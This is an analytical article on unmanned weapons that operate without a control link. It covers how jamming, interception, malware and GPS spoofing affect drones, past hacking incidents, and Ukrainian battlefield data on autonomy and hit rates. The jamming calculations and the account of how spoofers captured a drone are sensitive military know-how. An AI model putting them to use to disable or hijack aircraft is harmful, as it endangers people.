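# Autonomous weapons without a link to a human operator: resilience to interference and human control of lethal force

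## The control link and how it is attacked

An unmanned weapon is an aircraft, boat or ground vehicle that attacks with nobody aboard. Often a person elsewhere steers it, watching through its camera and sending commands over a control link, which is the radio, satellite or cable connection between the weapon and its operator. The uplink carries commands to the weapon, and the downlink carries video and data back, so the operator can look at a target and decide whether to attack it. An enemy can jam the link with noise, listen to it, or try to send its own commands through it. Armed forces and manufacturers have responded with weapons that can finish an attack after the link fails, and with some that need no link from launch. A weapon operating without a link avoids several kinds of attack, but nobody can correct it or call it back.

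How good that trade is depends on what the link was used for and which attacks go through it, since much of what people call drone hacking does not use the link.

### What the link carries

Steering demands the most from the link, because someone flying a drone by hand needs continuous video and needs each correction to arrive within a fraction of a second. The operator also uses the video to check that the weapon is aimed at the intended target. The weapon reports its position over the link, and the operator can send a corrected position or a new waypoint if its own navigation has drifted. The satellite-navigation signal comes from a separate source. The link also carries approval to fire, which is a single "yes" from a person who has seen the picture, and recall commands, which stop, divert or disarm the weapon after launch.

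These functions need very different amounts of data. Video takes on the order of millions of bits per second for the whole flight. A recall order is a single message of a few dozen bits, and on most flights nobody sends one. A designer can therefore drop some of these functions and keep others, so "works without a link" covers several quite different weapons.

Under full remote control, a person steers the aircraft for the whole flight. If the link fails, the aircraft can only do what its makers programmed in advance, such as circling or flying home.

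Other weapons can continue their attack if they lose the link after the operator has chosen the target. Onboard software, called terminal guidance, handles the last part of the flight. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the American Switchblade 600, a loitering munition, which waits over an area and then dives onto a target. Early versions could keep pursuing a selected target after losing the data link, though operators mostly flew them by hand until the final dive. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia, operators picked the final targets on their screens, and the quadcopters could likewise adjust their flight path after losing the signal.

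Another option is to keep the link only for recall, so that the weapon finds and attacks targets by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. Anduril, a US arms maker, has marketed its Altius drones as having an "operator on the loop", which roughly describes this arrangement. But its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator still makes the final decision on each target. If so, as Just Security observes, users require human approval for each attack even though the drone could attack without it.

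Finally, some weapons need no link to an operator once launched. The Israeli Harpy has been able to find and destroy radar transmitters unaided since the early 1990s. Ukrainian intelligence describes the Russian V2U, which appeared in February 2025, as an autonomous loitering munition. It can reportedly use AI to select and attack targets where radio control is impossible, though this account warrants some caution because it comes from Russia's opponent in the war.

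When a weapon strikes with its control link down, outside observers often cannot tell whether a person chose the target seconds earlier or nobody chose it. A 2021 United Nations report described the use of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters, without a data connection between operator and munition. Some analysts concluded that the drone was fully autonomous. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator carries out the drone's precision strikes.

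### Autonomous weapons and the loop

The usual definitions come from *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense policy directive most often cited by its number, 3000.09. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if it can choose targets and attack them with no further action by an operator after someone has activated it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A specific target group must be discrete, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and cannot be a general class such as all tanks of one model.

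The other common vocabulary classifies weapons by the person's place in a decision loop. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement before the weapon attacks. With a human on the loop, the weapon can attack by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves the attacks or watches to stop them. Just Security matches "in the loop" roughly to semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to what the Pentagon calls operator-supervised autonomous weapons. Operator-supervised weapons still count as autonomous under the directive, even though a person can stop them.

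*Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on lethal autonomous weapons, uses "on the loop" differently, as another name for semi-autonomous. Its example is a self-aiming rifle that times its own shot at a target a human has selected. The Pentagon would instead apply the phrase to weapons that select their own targets, and who selects the target is the most important distinction. This difference in usage matters when interpreting official promises. Bloomberg, in a story carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, reported that US targeting doctrine, as revised in April 2026, envisions a move from humans initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Both statements can be true, depending on what "in the loop" and "critical"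 mean.

The definitions of these categories do not refer to the control link. The Department of Defense classes "fire and forget" homing missiles as semi-autonomous, although the crew may have no way to reach one after launch. They qualify because crews fire them in such a way that the chosen target is probably the only thing the missile's seeker will find when it switches on. A ship's defensive gun that picks out incoming missiles by itself is autonomous, even if its operator sits next to the off switch and has an excellent link to it.

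A weapon can therefore be out of contact, autonomous, or both, and the hardest questions arise when it is both. A weapon can also move from one category towards another in flight. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a particular tank formation spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not settle whether the drones may search the area for tanks that supposedly belonged to the group. With a working link, an operator could choose again. Without one, somebody has to decide before launch whether the drones should give up or search, and if they search, it becomes hard to maintain that a person selected what they hit.

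The American definition is broad. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, treat it as the standard view, which the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch share in substance, and note that it covers anti-radar missiles, missile interceptors and even landmines. (The directive itself exempts mines from its rules.) In 2017 Britain's defence ministry used a narrower definition, reserving the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", so it could say that it had no fully autonomous weapons and wanted none. Since then, experts meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN-backed treaty under which states discuss these weapons by consensus, have agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons. According to Lundgren and Wood, it largely follows the American one, with loss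 of life added.

The American wording may change. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026).

### What each kind of attack touches

Technology and Society lists five ways to take over an unmanned aircraft: tampering with its embedded systems, malicious software, wireless hacking, GPS spoofing and jamming. The list is reasonable, but sorting attacks by what they act on is more useful for judging what a weapon gains by dropping its link.

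Jamming drowns a radio signal in noise so that the receiver cannot read it. It always acts at a receiver, so noise at the weapon's antenna blocks the uplink, and noise at the operator's antenna blocks the downlink. Noise on satellite-navigation frequencies blocks neither, because it affects a separate receiver that is not part of the control link. Militaries usually classify jamming as electronic warfare rather than cyber attack, because it puts no data into a computer and does not require a software flaw. The Department of Defense's list of reasons why a weapon might fail includes enemy cyber-attacks separately from jamming, spoofing and decoys.

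Interception means listening in on the link, typically the downlink. The link keeps working, so the operator may never notice. Encryption protects against interception.

An attacker who takes over the command channel sends commands over the uplink, and the weapon obeys them. This is much harder than jamming because the attacker has to imitate the operator's radio. If the link uses authentication (a cryptographic check that a message comes from the right sender), the attacker also needs the keys or a flaw in the software. Wesson and Humphreys (2013) warned that civil drones would need protection against takeover as well as jamming, since someone might take control of an aircraft to use it as a weapon.

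An attacker can break into the operator's computers at the ground station using malware, stolen passwords or a corrupted supplier. Even a perfectly secure radio link would not stop the attacker from sending commands, because the compromised station would encrypt and authenticate them just as it does the operator's.

Spoofing means sending a false signal that the receiver takes for a real one. In discussions of drones, the word nearly always refers to satellite navigation. GPS signals come from satellites, and the aircraft's receiver works out its own position from them without the ground station. Satellite-navigation spoofing is therefore not an attack on the uplink, and an aircraft with no control link is still open to it if it navigates by satellite. In a passage that the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory quotes, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for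 the US Congress, mistakenly described the spoofer as counterfeiting "the GPS signal going from the ground control station" to the aircraft, a signal that does not exist.

### Why jamming is cheap

A radio signal travelling through open space weakens with the square of the distance. What counts at the weapon's receiver is how strongly the jammer arrives compared with the operator:

jammer ÷ operator = (jammer's power ÷ operator's power) × (distance to operator ÷ distance to jammer)²

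Suppose the operator and the jammer transmit with equal power in the channel, and the drone is 10 km from the operator and 1 km from the jammer. The jammer's signal is then (10 ÷ 1)² = 100 times as strong as the operator's when it reaches the drone, a difference of 20 decibels. This jammer would need a hundredth of a watt to match an operator transmitting at one watt.

The jammer's signal also gets stronger relative to the operator's as the drone nears its target, because defenders tend to put jammers next to the things they want to protect. If the operator and the jammer are 11 km apart and the drone flies straight from the operator to the jammer, the two signals are equally strong halfway along. The jammer's signal is 100 times stronger when the drone is 1 km from the jammer, and about 12,000 times stronger at 100 metres. The link is therefore most likely to fail in the last stretch before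 the target, where the operator has most to look at and decide, and terminal guidance is designed to cover this stretch.

The downlink fares better in this picture. To spoil the video, the jammer has to overpower the drone's transmitter at the operator's antenna, and with the drone 1 km short of the target it is 11 km from that antenna while the drone is 10 km from it. At equal power the jammer arrives slightly weaker than the drone. In principle, then, an operator may go on watching a weapon that no longer receives any commands. (All this assumes open space. Real drones fly low, and hills, buildings and the curve of the earth often get in the way of the more distant transmitter, which may well be the operator's.)

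Operators can offset much of the jammer's advantage with spread-spectrum radio. The calculation assumed that the jammer and the transmitter put equal power into the channel, but spread spectrum makes this harder for the jammer. The transmitter spreads its message over a much wider band than the message needs, or hops rapidly between many frequencies, in a pattern shared only with the receiver. A jammer without the pattern has to spread its power too. If it has to cover 100 channels, it can put only a hundredth of its power into each, which cancels its advantage of 100.

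The benefit depends heavily on how much data the link must carry, and is roughly the width of the band divided by the data rate. On a link 2 megahertz wide, steering commands at 20,000 bits per second gain a factor of 100, which in the example is just enough to match the jammer. A recall order at 200 bits per second gains a factor of 10,000 and gets through by a wide margin. Video at 2 million bits per second gains nothing. A jammer that stops a person from flying a weapon may therefore not stop them from recalling it, although without video they may have little idea whether they should.

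Directional antennas also help. If the weapon's antenna picks up 100 times more from the operator's direction than from the jammer's, it cancels the jammer's 100-fold advantage. This is fairly easy for a large aircraft that talks to a satellite, since its dish points upward, away from jammers on the ground. On a small, cheap drone, the antenna adds weight and cost, and something has to keep it pointing the right way while the drone turns.

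The other side can counter any of these measures by adding power, adding jammers or moving them closer. But a strong jammer also reveals its position, and weapons that home on radio transmitters have existed for decades. The outcome depends more on what each side can spend than on what is technically possible. Because received power falls with the square of the distance, the side transmitting from closer to the receiver needs less power and can spend less.

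Satellite navigation signals are at a far greater disadvantage because GPS satellites orbit at about 20,000 km. By the same formula, the signal from a jammer 1 km away would be about 400 million times stronger at the receiver than the signal from a satellite transmitting at equal power. GPS already uses spread-spectrum signals, which offset part of this difference but far from all of it.

### Four cases from 2009 to 2012

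Four incidents are still the usual examples of hacked drones. The public record does not show an outsider sending commands over a military aircraft's uplink in any of them.

The earliest case concerns the Predator, the armed drone that the United States flew over Iraq. Small Wars Journal's *Insurgents hack U.S. drones* (2009) reproduces the opening of the Wall Street Journal report that broke the story: militants had used $26 off-the-shelf software to pick up the aircraft's live video from an unprotected part of the link. Isegoria's *Insurgents Have Not Hacked U.S. Drones* (2009) reproduces more of the same report, which explains how the military found out. In late 2008 US personnel seized a Shiite militant's laptop containing recorded drone video, and in July 2009 they found more on other laptops.

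The Pentagon confirmed the interception, according to Mark (2009), *Militants Hack Unencrypted Drone Feeds*, and officials added that they had no proof of anyone altering a flight or disrupting a mission. The Christian Science Monitor's *Predator drone download by Iraqi insurgents wasn't 'hacking'* (2009) objected to the Journal's headline because the militants had received a broadcast but had not taken control of anything. Other parts of the story are less well supported. Some officials concluded that Iran had trained and funded the groups involved, and the Journal raised the possibility that the video had helped someone escape a strike. Only one unnamed defence official, quoted in *US fixed drones hacked by Iraqi insurgents* (2009), said that the military had since fixed the problem.

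In *Intercepting U.S. Surveillance Videos* (2009), Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, suspected that military video was left unencrypted because encryption was difficult when engineers designed the aircraft, distributing and managing the keys is a burden, and encryption costs money. The Journal's sources gave similar reasons, in a passage that Willison (2009) highlighted in *Insurgents Hack U.S. Drones*. A fix would have caused delays and raised the price, and some officials feared that encryption would slow the sharing of urgent video with allies. This history is relevant to any proposal to save the link by securing it better, because the remedy for interception was well known in 2009 and the people in charge had understandable reasons for putting it off.

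The second case is malware at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, from which crews flew Predator and Reaper drones overseas. In October 2011 Wired reported, citing unnamed sources, that a virus had infected the crews' ground stations and was logging their keystrokes. Within days the Air Force replied that the malware stole log-in details and did not log keystrokes, that it was on a support network separate from the flight controls, and that the pilots' ability to fly safely was never in doubt. Both sides agreed that there was an infection and that missions continued, but the public has only their conflicting accounts of how far it spread. The Air Force traced the malware to portable hard drives, so it did not enter through the radio link. A weapon that flies without a link still gets its software, maps and target data from computers that can be infected in the same way.

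Iran's capture of an RQ-170, an American stealth surveillance drone, is the least certain of the four. In December 2011 Iran displayed the drone, largely intact, and declared that its cyberwarfare unit had brought it down. President Obama later acknowledged that the aircraft was American and asked for it back, which confirmed that Iran had the drone but not how Iran got it. An Iranian engineer claimed in an interview that Iran had jammed the link to the operators, which pushed the aircraft into an autopilot mode that used GPS alone to find its way home. According to the engineer, Iran then fed it false coordinates that placed it near its base in Afghanistan, so that it landed in Iran.

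Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012), in *Drone Hack*, call the Iranian claims "highly questionable". The drone should have been using the encrypted military GPS signal, which is extremely hard to counterfeit. They mention that some experts had conjectured a way around this. If the designers had programmed the drone to fall back on civil GPS when it lost the military signal, an attacker could have jammed the military signal and spoofed the civil one. That remains a conjecture about how the RQ-170 worked, and a malfunction could also have brought the drone down. The Iranian story still gives a coherent account of how two attacks might combine. Jamming does not give anyone control of a drone, but it can force the drone to rely on another input that is easier to fake.

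The last case is the best documented because the attackers published it. On June 19, 2012, at the invitation of the Department of Homeland Security, a team from the University of Texas at Austin set out to capture a drone by spoofing at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. They used their own Hornet Mini, a helicopter drone about five feet long, in its standard configuration. It was similar to those police forces flew, and Wesson and Humphreys put its price at $80,000 in Scientific American's *Better Security Measures Are Needed Before Drones Roam the U.S. Airspace*. The drone relied on civil GPS, which is unencrypted and at the time had no authentication.

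The Hornet Mini hovered on autopilot at about 60 feet. From a hilltop about 620 metres away, the team transmitted counterfeit GPS signals that at first matched the real ones but were slightly stronger, so the receiver followed them without interruption. When the team made the false signals drift, the receiver computed a movement that was not happening, and the autopilot flew the other way to compensate. In some runs the false signals indicated a climb, and the drone dropped. The drone took its height from an altimeter and ignored GPS height, but its navigation software still used GPS vertical speed to predict its next position, so the false signals could still make it descend.

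In its release *Todd Humphreys' Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV*, the University of Texas at Austin described the result as the first known unequivocal demonstration that such a capture was technically feasible. It treated the Iranian incident as underscoring the fear of spoofing without proving it, which seems right. Kerns, Shepard and colleagues published a peer-reviewed analysis in 2014, *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing*.

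This experiment supports only limited conclusions, because the target was a civil drone using civil GPS and the team controlled it in three dimensions only briefly. Shepard and colleagues explain that making a drone crash with a spoofer is not hard, but steering it precisely requires continuously knowing its true position to within metres and modelling how its autopilot will react. The auditors' description of an aircraft simply passing "under the control" of the spoofer is therefore quite inaccurate.

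Humphreys (2012), in *Taking It to the House*, told a congressional subcommittee that building a GPS spoofer was beyond the average person, but that software-defined radio and commercial signal simulators were bringing spoofers within reach of "ordinary malefactors". He also testified that even the best defences are not foolproof. His team advised having the aircraft detect the false signal and switch to navigation that does not use GPS.

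The spoofer did not interfere with the control link during the test. The team kept a safety pilot on hand because a drone could drift out of control at any moment once the spoofer had captured its receiver, and the pilot could save it only over that link.

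## What a weapon gains by working without a link

Armed forces give up the link mainly to gain resilience, which here means the chance that a weapon completes its mission under a given amount of interference. Resilience is different from accuracy, which is how often the weapon hits when there is no jamming. A good pilot with clear video may hit more targets than any software on a test range and still lose most drones to interference at the front.

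### A worked example

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a drone's link to its pilot survives on 25% of flights, and that the pilot hits the target on 80% of those flights and on none of the others. The drone then hits on 0.25 × 80% = 20% of flights. Suppose also that onboard guidance, which needs no link, hits on 50% of flights with or without jamming. A designer can also keep the link and let onboard guidance take over when it fails, which raises the hit rate to 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 50% = 57.5%.

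In heavy jamming, then, replacing the pilot with a worse shot more than doubles the hit rate. In light jamming, with the link surviving on 90% of flights, the same swap lowers it:

| Design | Link survives on 25% of flights | Link survives on 90% of flights |
|---|---|---|
| Remote control only | 20% | 72% |
| No link | 50% | 50% |
| Link, with onboard guidance as backup | 57.5% | 77% |

An independent weapon hits more often than a remotely controlled one only if the link survives on fewer than 62.5% of flights (50 ÷ 80), so the gain from having no link depends on how much jamming the weapon meets. The backup design has the highest hit rate in both columns. It does better than remote control because the software saves some flights that would otherwise fail, and better than independence because the pilot, when available, hits more often than the software. If the software became more accurate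 than the pilot, the link would no longer raise the hit rate, and keeping it would require some other reason.

All this assumes that the drone detects that the link has gone and takes over the flying without crashing or losing sight of the target. If the link survives on 25% of flights, the backup design performs worse than full independence when fewer than four in five handovers succeed.

The 57.5% hit rate also depends on the software being able to complete the attack wherever the link drops, even if nobody has chosen a target yet. Terminal guidance can't do this, because an operator must first lock onto a target. Suppose that of every 100 flights, 25 keep the link, 50 lose it after the operator has locked on, and 25 lose it earlier. A drone with only terminal guidance then hits on 20 of the first group and 25 of the second, or 45 flights in total. Letting the drone find its own targets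 on the remaining 25 flights adds 12.5 hits. In this example, two thirds of the improvement over remote control comes from software that never selects a target. This affects how much autonomy the military argument can justify.

### Losses and hit rates in Ukraine

The clearest count of losses comes from *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025), an account of six months serving in the Donbas with a Ukrainian team that flew first-person-view (FPV) drones. These are small, single-use quadcopters that a pilot steers by radio, using video goggles. On 43% of sorties the drone reached the right target, hit it and exploded. Enemy jamming brought down 31%. Unannounced jamming by the team's own side accounted for about 3%, and interference from other drones for at least another 3%. The success rate falls to between 20% and 30% if it includes missions the team turned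 down because of weather, faults or interference. The figures cover one team in one of the sectors with the heaviest fighting, but Jajcay had no commercial interest in the drones and came home disillusioned with them.

His numbers allow a rough estimate of what onboard guidance could have gained. Jamming and interference took about 37 sorties in every 100. Of the other 63, 43 succeeded, or 68%. Had onboard guidance rescued every one of the lost flights and then done as well as the pilots did on the rest, the team's success rate would have risen from 43% to 68%. That is a large improvement, though nowhere near a tripling. (It leaves out links that failed because the drone dropped behind a hill or building, for which Jajcay gives no separate figure, and it ignores the missions the team never flew.)

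Russian soldiers have claimed much heavier losses. A frontline counter-drone unit told the newspaper Izvestia that 90% of Ukrainian FPV drones near Bakhmut failed to reach their targets, according to EurAsian Times' *90% Ukrainian FVP Drones ‘Fall Prey’ To Russian EW Attacks*. The unit blamed distance and terrain as well as jamming. It had an interest in reporting a high number, but Ukrainian operators have given similar figures.

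In March 2025, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* by Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to Kyiv (Breaking Defense, 2025). Frontline operators told her that small, cheap FPV drones typically succeed in only 10 to 15% of missions, and that highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50%. Her main finding is that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%.

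The technology behind this figure is modest. It is mainly terminal guidance, which takes over once the pilot has confirmed the target. In a demonstration by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes such modules, the pilot selected a moving truck and flipped a switch, after which one algorithm tracked the truck on camera and another flew the drone. Russian units often protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach about 200 to 300 metres. According to CSIS, recognition software that used to work from 300 metres now works from about 1 km on average in combat, so the drone can lock on before it enters the jammed zone. At 100 km/h, it crosses the last 300 metres in about 11 seconds. A few seconds of autonomy can therefore save a flight that jamming would have ended, while the pilot still chooses the target.

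How far to trust the 70–80% is another matter. Bondar reports that interviewees from several military organisations and companies agreed on the figures, so they come from a mixture of users and sellers, and agreement among them is weaker evidence than a trial. Four features of the comparison probably make the gain look larger than the part that comes from resisting jamming:

- The low starting point includes poor pilots. Against a skilled pilot who hits 40% of the time, 75% is less than a doubling. Some of the benefit comes from replacing skill, which would be welcome even with no jammer for miles.
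- Much depends on which flights count. If the 70–80% covers only drones whose pilots got close enough to lock on, and half of all drones never get that far, the rate per launch is below 40%.
- The standard for a hit is loose. Operators spoke of a "reasonable impact radius", meaning that the drone will probably hit the tank but not necessarily where it is weakest.
- Few drones had the software. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, a year in which it built nearly 2 million drones in all. The better equipment may well have gone to the better units.

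CSIS adds that the software reduces the number of drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two. This largely restates the hit rates and so isn't separate confirmation of them, since a drone that hits 12% of the time needs about eight attempts per hit and one that hits 75% of the time needs between one and two.

The improvement is still real. Jajcay's team lost nearly a third of its sorties to enemy jamming, and terminal guidance addresses that loss. For an average team, a twofold improvement seems easier to defend than a fourfold one.

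Resistance to jamming also doesn't protect a weapon from guns and missiles. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* describes research by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence institute, based on information from Ukrainian officers. The research found that about one strike drone in ten reaches a heavily defended target, with air defence the limiting factor. It also found that hit rates for GMLRS, a guided rocket that nobody steers after launch, fell from nearly 70% in 2022 to around 30% in 2023–2024, and often to about 8% in 2025, as Russian air defences adapted.

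### Operation Spiderweb

The attackers in Operation Spiderweb planned for lost links. They used 117 FPV drones, according to NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defence ministry. FPV drones can fly little more than a dozen kilometres, so lorries carried them to within 5 to 10 km of the Russian air bases. The local drivers did not know what they were carrying, and the container roofs opened by remote command. The pilots were elsewhere, and their link to the drones was a weak point.

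Janes, the defence-intelligence publisher, notes that one image from footage of the attack shows a drone's software flying it to preset waypoints, and judges that operators probably took manual control once the drones arrived. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) identifies the software as ArduPilot, a free autopilot long popular with hobbyists, and says that it kept drones on course when the pilots temporarily lost signal. An autopilot of this kind can follow a route without recognising anything at the end of it.

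The claims about AI come mostly from the Ukrainian side. The SBU, the security service that ran the operation, said that some drones lost signal and switched to using AI along a preplanned route. That could mean software that recognises a bomber and steers into it, or little more than the autopilot. Chatham House mentions reports that Ukraine trained its software on old Russian aircraft in museums, which would suggest that it could recognise aircraft. CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, thinks machine vision may have guided the final approach but finds no direct evidence of this. It says operators steered the drones at weak points, such as fuel tanks, that planners had marked beforehand. Grey Dynamics' *Operation Spiderweb* infers slow onboard AI from pauses in one drone's footage, but a pilot waiting for delayed video would also pause.

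On this evidence, Spiderweb looks like an example of the backup design, but the evidence doesn't show how much the backup helped. The SBU's "some drones" could mean three or fifty, and nobody outside the SBU can tell which of the burning aircraft, if any, a drone hit after losing contact with its pilot.

### The V2U

Russia's V2U is a stronger candidate for a weapon that finds targets by itself, and almost all the evidence on it comes from Ukrainians who have taken apart recovered drones. Ukraine's military intelligence, which says the drone selects targets with AI, found a Chinese minicomputer with an Nvidia processor aboard, according to Hubina (2025), in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*. The agency also found only one satellite-navigation module and concluded that the drone probably navigates by comparing its camera images with stored photographs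 of the ground, as Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s V2U drone uses AI for autonomous strikes in Ukraine’s Sumy Oblast* reports.

The V2Us that the agency examined in 2025 nevertheless had a link, a mobile-phone modem for manual control with a SIM card from a Ukrainian network. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist, later showed a V2U with an empty space where the modem had been, according to Mezha. In February 2026 he found one with a mesh modem, a radio that passes messages from drone to drone. Such networks can carry control signals, according to Militarnyi's *Russian V2U Drone Equipped with Chinese Mesh Modem to Increase Efficiency*. Russia has evidently built several versions of the V2U, and only some of them lack a link.

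In March 2025 Bondar wrote that full autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield in Ukraine. By April 2026, in CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, she judged that Russia had "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system in combat. She relies on Ukrainian analysis of V2Us that lacked the parts an operator would need to control them but had enough computing power to run recognition software. She also cites the drones' flight through jammed areas, their independent selection of targets, and their flying in groups, apparently using visual markings to coordinate.

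The missing radio parts are good evidence that nobody was steering those aircraft. The processor shows what software the drone could run, but not what it did run. Target selection is the hardest to establish from wreckage, because a drone with no radio that dives onto a parked lorry may have flown to a location entered before launch. That would not make it an autonomous weapon under the American definition. A strike on a vehicle that drove into the area after launch would be much stronger evidence that the drone selected its own target.

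Claims about swarming need similar care. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reports groups of two to about six drones, and one attack in May 2025 that Beskrestnov attributed to a "swarm of seven". The journal inferred from his accounts that the drones cooperate, but Ukrainian intelligence had not addressed that question. Seven drones following the same programmed route could look much like a cooperating group to observers on the ground.

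Bondar's "likely" seems about right for now, and better evidence may be slow to arrive. Small Wars Journal (2026) points out that weapons with little or no data link may leave no operator logs or video. Investigators can ask for the recording of a piloted strike, but after a strike by a V2U without a modem, they have only fragments and witnesses unless Russia releases the mission files.

### Silence, reaction time, range and numbers

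A weapon without a link sends no radio signals for an enemy to locate, and neither does its crew, which protects both. Forces News, summarising work by RUSI, reports that Russian units such as the Rubicon Centre hunt Ukrainian drone operators. CEPA observes that preset routes in the Spiderweb operation reduced the signals that might have revealed it. A crew that sends no signals can still be seen from the air, and must still get its drones to a launch site.

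Working without a link also removes the transmission delay, because onboard software works from the current picture. CSIS reports that FPV pilots may face a lag of two to three seconds, presumably on poor connections, since flying a quadcopter by hand with that much lag would be nearly impossible. A lorry at 60 km/h travels 33 to 50 metres in that time, so the pilot is aiming at a place the lorry has left.

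Radio reach is a limit even when no one is jamming. Over flat, open ground, the greatest distance at which two antennas can reach each other in a straight line is roughly

distance in km = 4.1 × (√height of one antenna + √height of the other), with heights in metres.

An operator's antenna 2 metres above the ground can reach a drone about 47 km away if the drone is flying at 100 metres, but only about 10 km away if it is flying at 1 metre. Jajcay's pilots sat up to 10 km from their targets and often lost contact near the ground, where buildings and hills reduced the range below these figures. Some pilots flew the drone higher, pointed it at the target and hoped that momentum would carry it there.

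Ukraine's long-range drones have to fly most of the way without steady contact. According to CSIS, they cross a strip of jammers about 60 km wide along the Russian border, and a typical route has more than 1,000 waypoints. An onboard computer works out the drone's position by comparing the view below with stored satellite images. But the Lyutyi, the drone reportedly behind up to 80% of successful attacks on Russian refineries, still depended mainly on manual control for its final approach when CSIS interviewed one of its operators. One of his targets was over 1,250 km away. Ukrainian officials would not say how the link worked at that distance, but its existence suggests that they still valued a human pilot for the final approach.

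Weapons that work without a link also free up radio frequencies. Jajcay describes as many as a dozen drone teams sharing a handful of frequencies, sometimes waiting half an hour for one to come free. When friendly jammers were on, his drones could not take off, sometimes for hours, and Russian teams had the same problem. A side whose weapons need no radio could jam everything in the area and keep attacking. For a force as a whole, this may be the most valuable gain, and hit rates for individual drones do not measure it.

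Finally, one person can send out more weapons. An FPV pilot flies one drone at a time, and Jajcay's sorties took about 15 minutes from request to strike in the best conditions. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* cites a 2007 study that put the limit at five vehicles per controller, even with perfect autonomous systems, and says that 100 drones is possible today. If 100 drones fly at once for 15 minutes, the controller has nine seconds for each one. Operators also need less training. The basic course for Ukrainian drone pilots takes about five weeks, according to Jajcay, while CSIS was told that soldiers learn the automated functions in 30 minutes to a day.

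### The military case and its limits

The argument for independence is most pressing for forces that expect to fight with their communications cut. Michael Carey, who heads a group working on AI governance, makes it in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Lieber Institute, West Point, 2026). Approving every attack requires a working link, time to decide and an operator with attention to spare, and Carey argues that all three are scarce in Ukraine. Drones make movement close to suicidal in a belt that one Ukrainian commander puts at roughly 25 km deep on each side of the front, and jamming routinely cuts operators' links inside it. Where the links hold, operators report more engagements than they can properly review. If an army has to approve each attack by radio, its enemy can therefore stop the attacks by jamming the link. DroneXL (2026), a trade site, makes the same point about any drone that needs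 a live link.

Competition strengthens the case for weapons that work without a link, because if only one side can attack despite jamming, the other has a strong reason to develop the same ability. According to Small Wars Journal, the pressure to use autonomous systems will grow as they become more effective.

The argument is weakest where it moves from finishing an attack without a link to choosing a target without one. Carey himself writes that the human contribution often ends at lock-on, hundreds of metres from impact, and by then a person has picked the target. DroneXL reported in June 2026 that the most effective AI-guided drones in Ukraine still worked this way. The Ukrainian officials Bondar interviewed wanted as much autonomy as possible but still meant to leave engagement decisions to people. Attacking a fixed target such as a refinery does not require a weapon that chooses targets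 either, because planners can select the target weeks ahead and the drone only has to reach it.

The remaining targets are moving ones that nobody can lock onto before the link fails, such as a missile launcher that changes position far behind the front, or vehicles inside a belt of jamming too wide to see across. For these, an armed force must choose between a weapon that searches for its own target and no drone attack. The military case depends mainly on how often such targets come up and how much they matter. The Ukrainian hit rates do not settle this question because they describe drones whose pilots had already found a target.

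Other weapons may do the job just as well. Jajcay could not remember a single drone strike on a target beyond the range of mortars. A mortar shell cost less than $100, against about $500 for a drone sortie, jamming could not stop it, and a good crew could have rounds on target within five minutes. RUSI's *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with ‘Drones’* warns NATO against relying on massed drones for killing power, because Ukraine is among the best in the world at using them and has still slowly lost ground. Ukraine may have had little choice because it was short of soldiers. NATO is richer and has aircraft and artillery, so it has more alternatives, including drones controlled through fibre-optic cable, which no one can jam.

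The case for weapons that search for targets also depends on how well they recognise objects, and field reports on this are much less encouraging than the headline hit rates. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that drones with machine learning still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target, and generally needed some communication too. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer with Ukraine's National Guard called the existing capability "task-level autonomy", meaning functions such as tracking and terminal guidance. CSIS likewise found onboard AI limited to basic recognition and tracking. It performed worse in fog, rain, snow, darkness and built-up areas, and when the enemy used decoys, and developers had to keep retraining their models as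 conditions changed.

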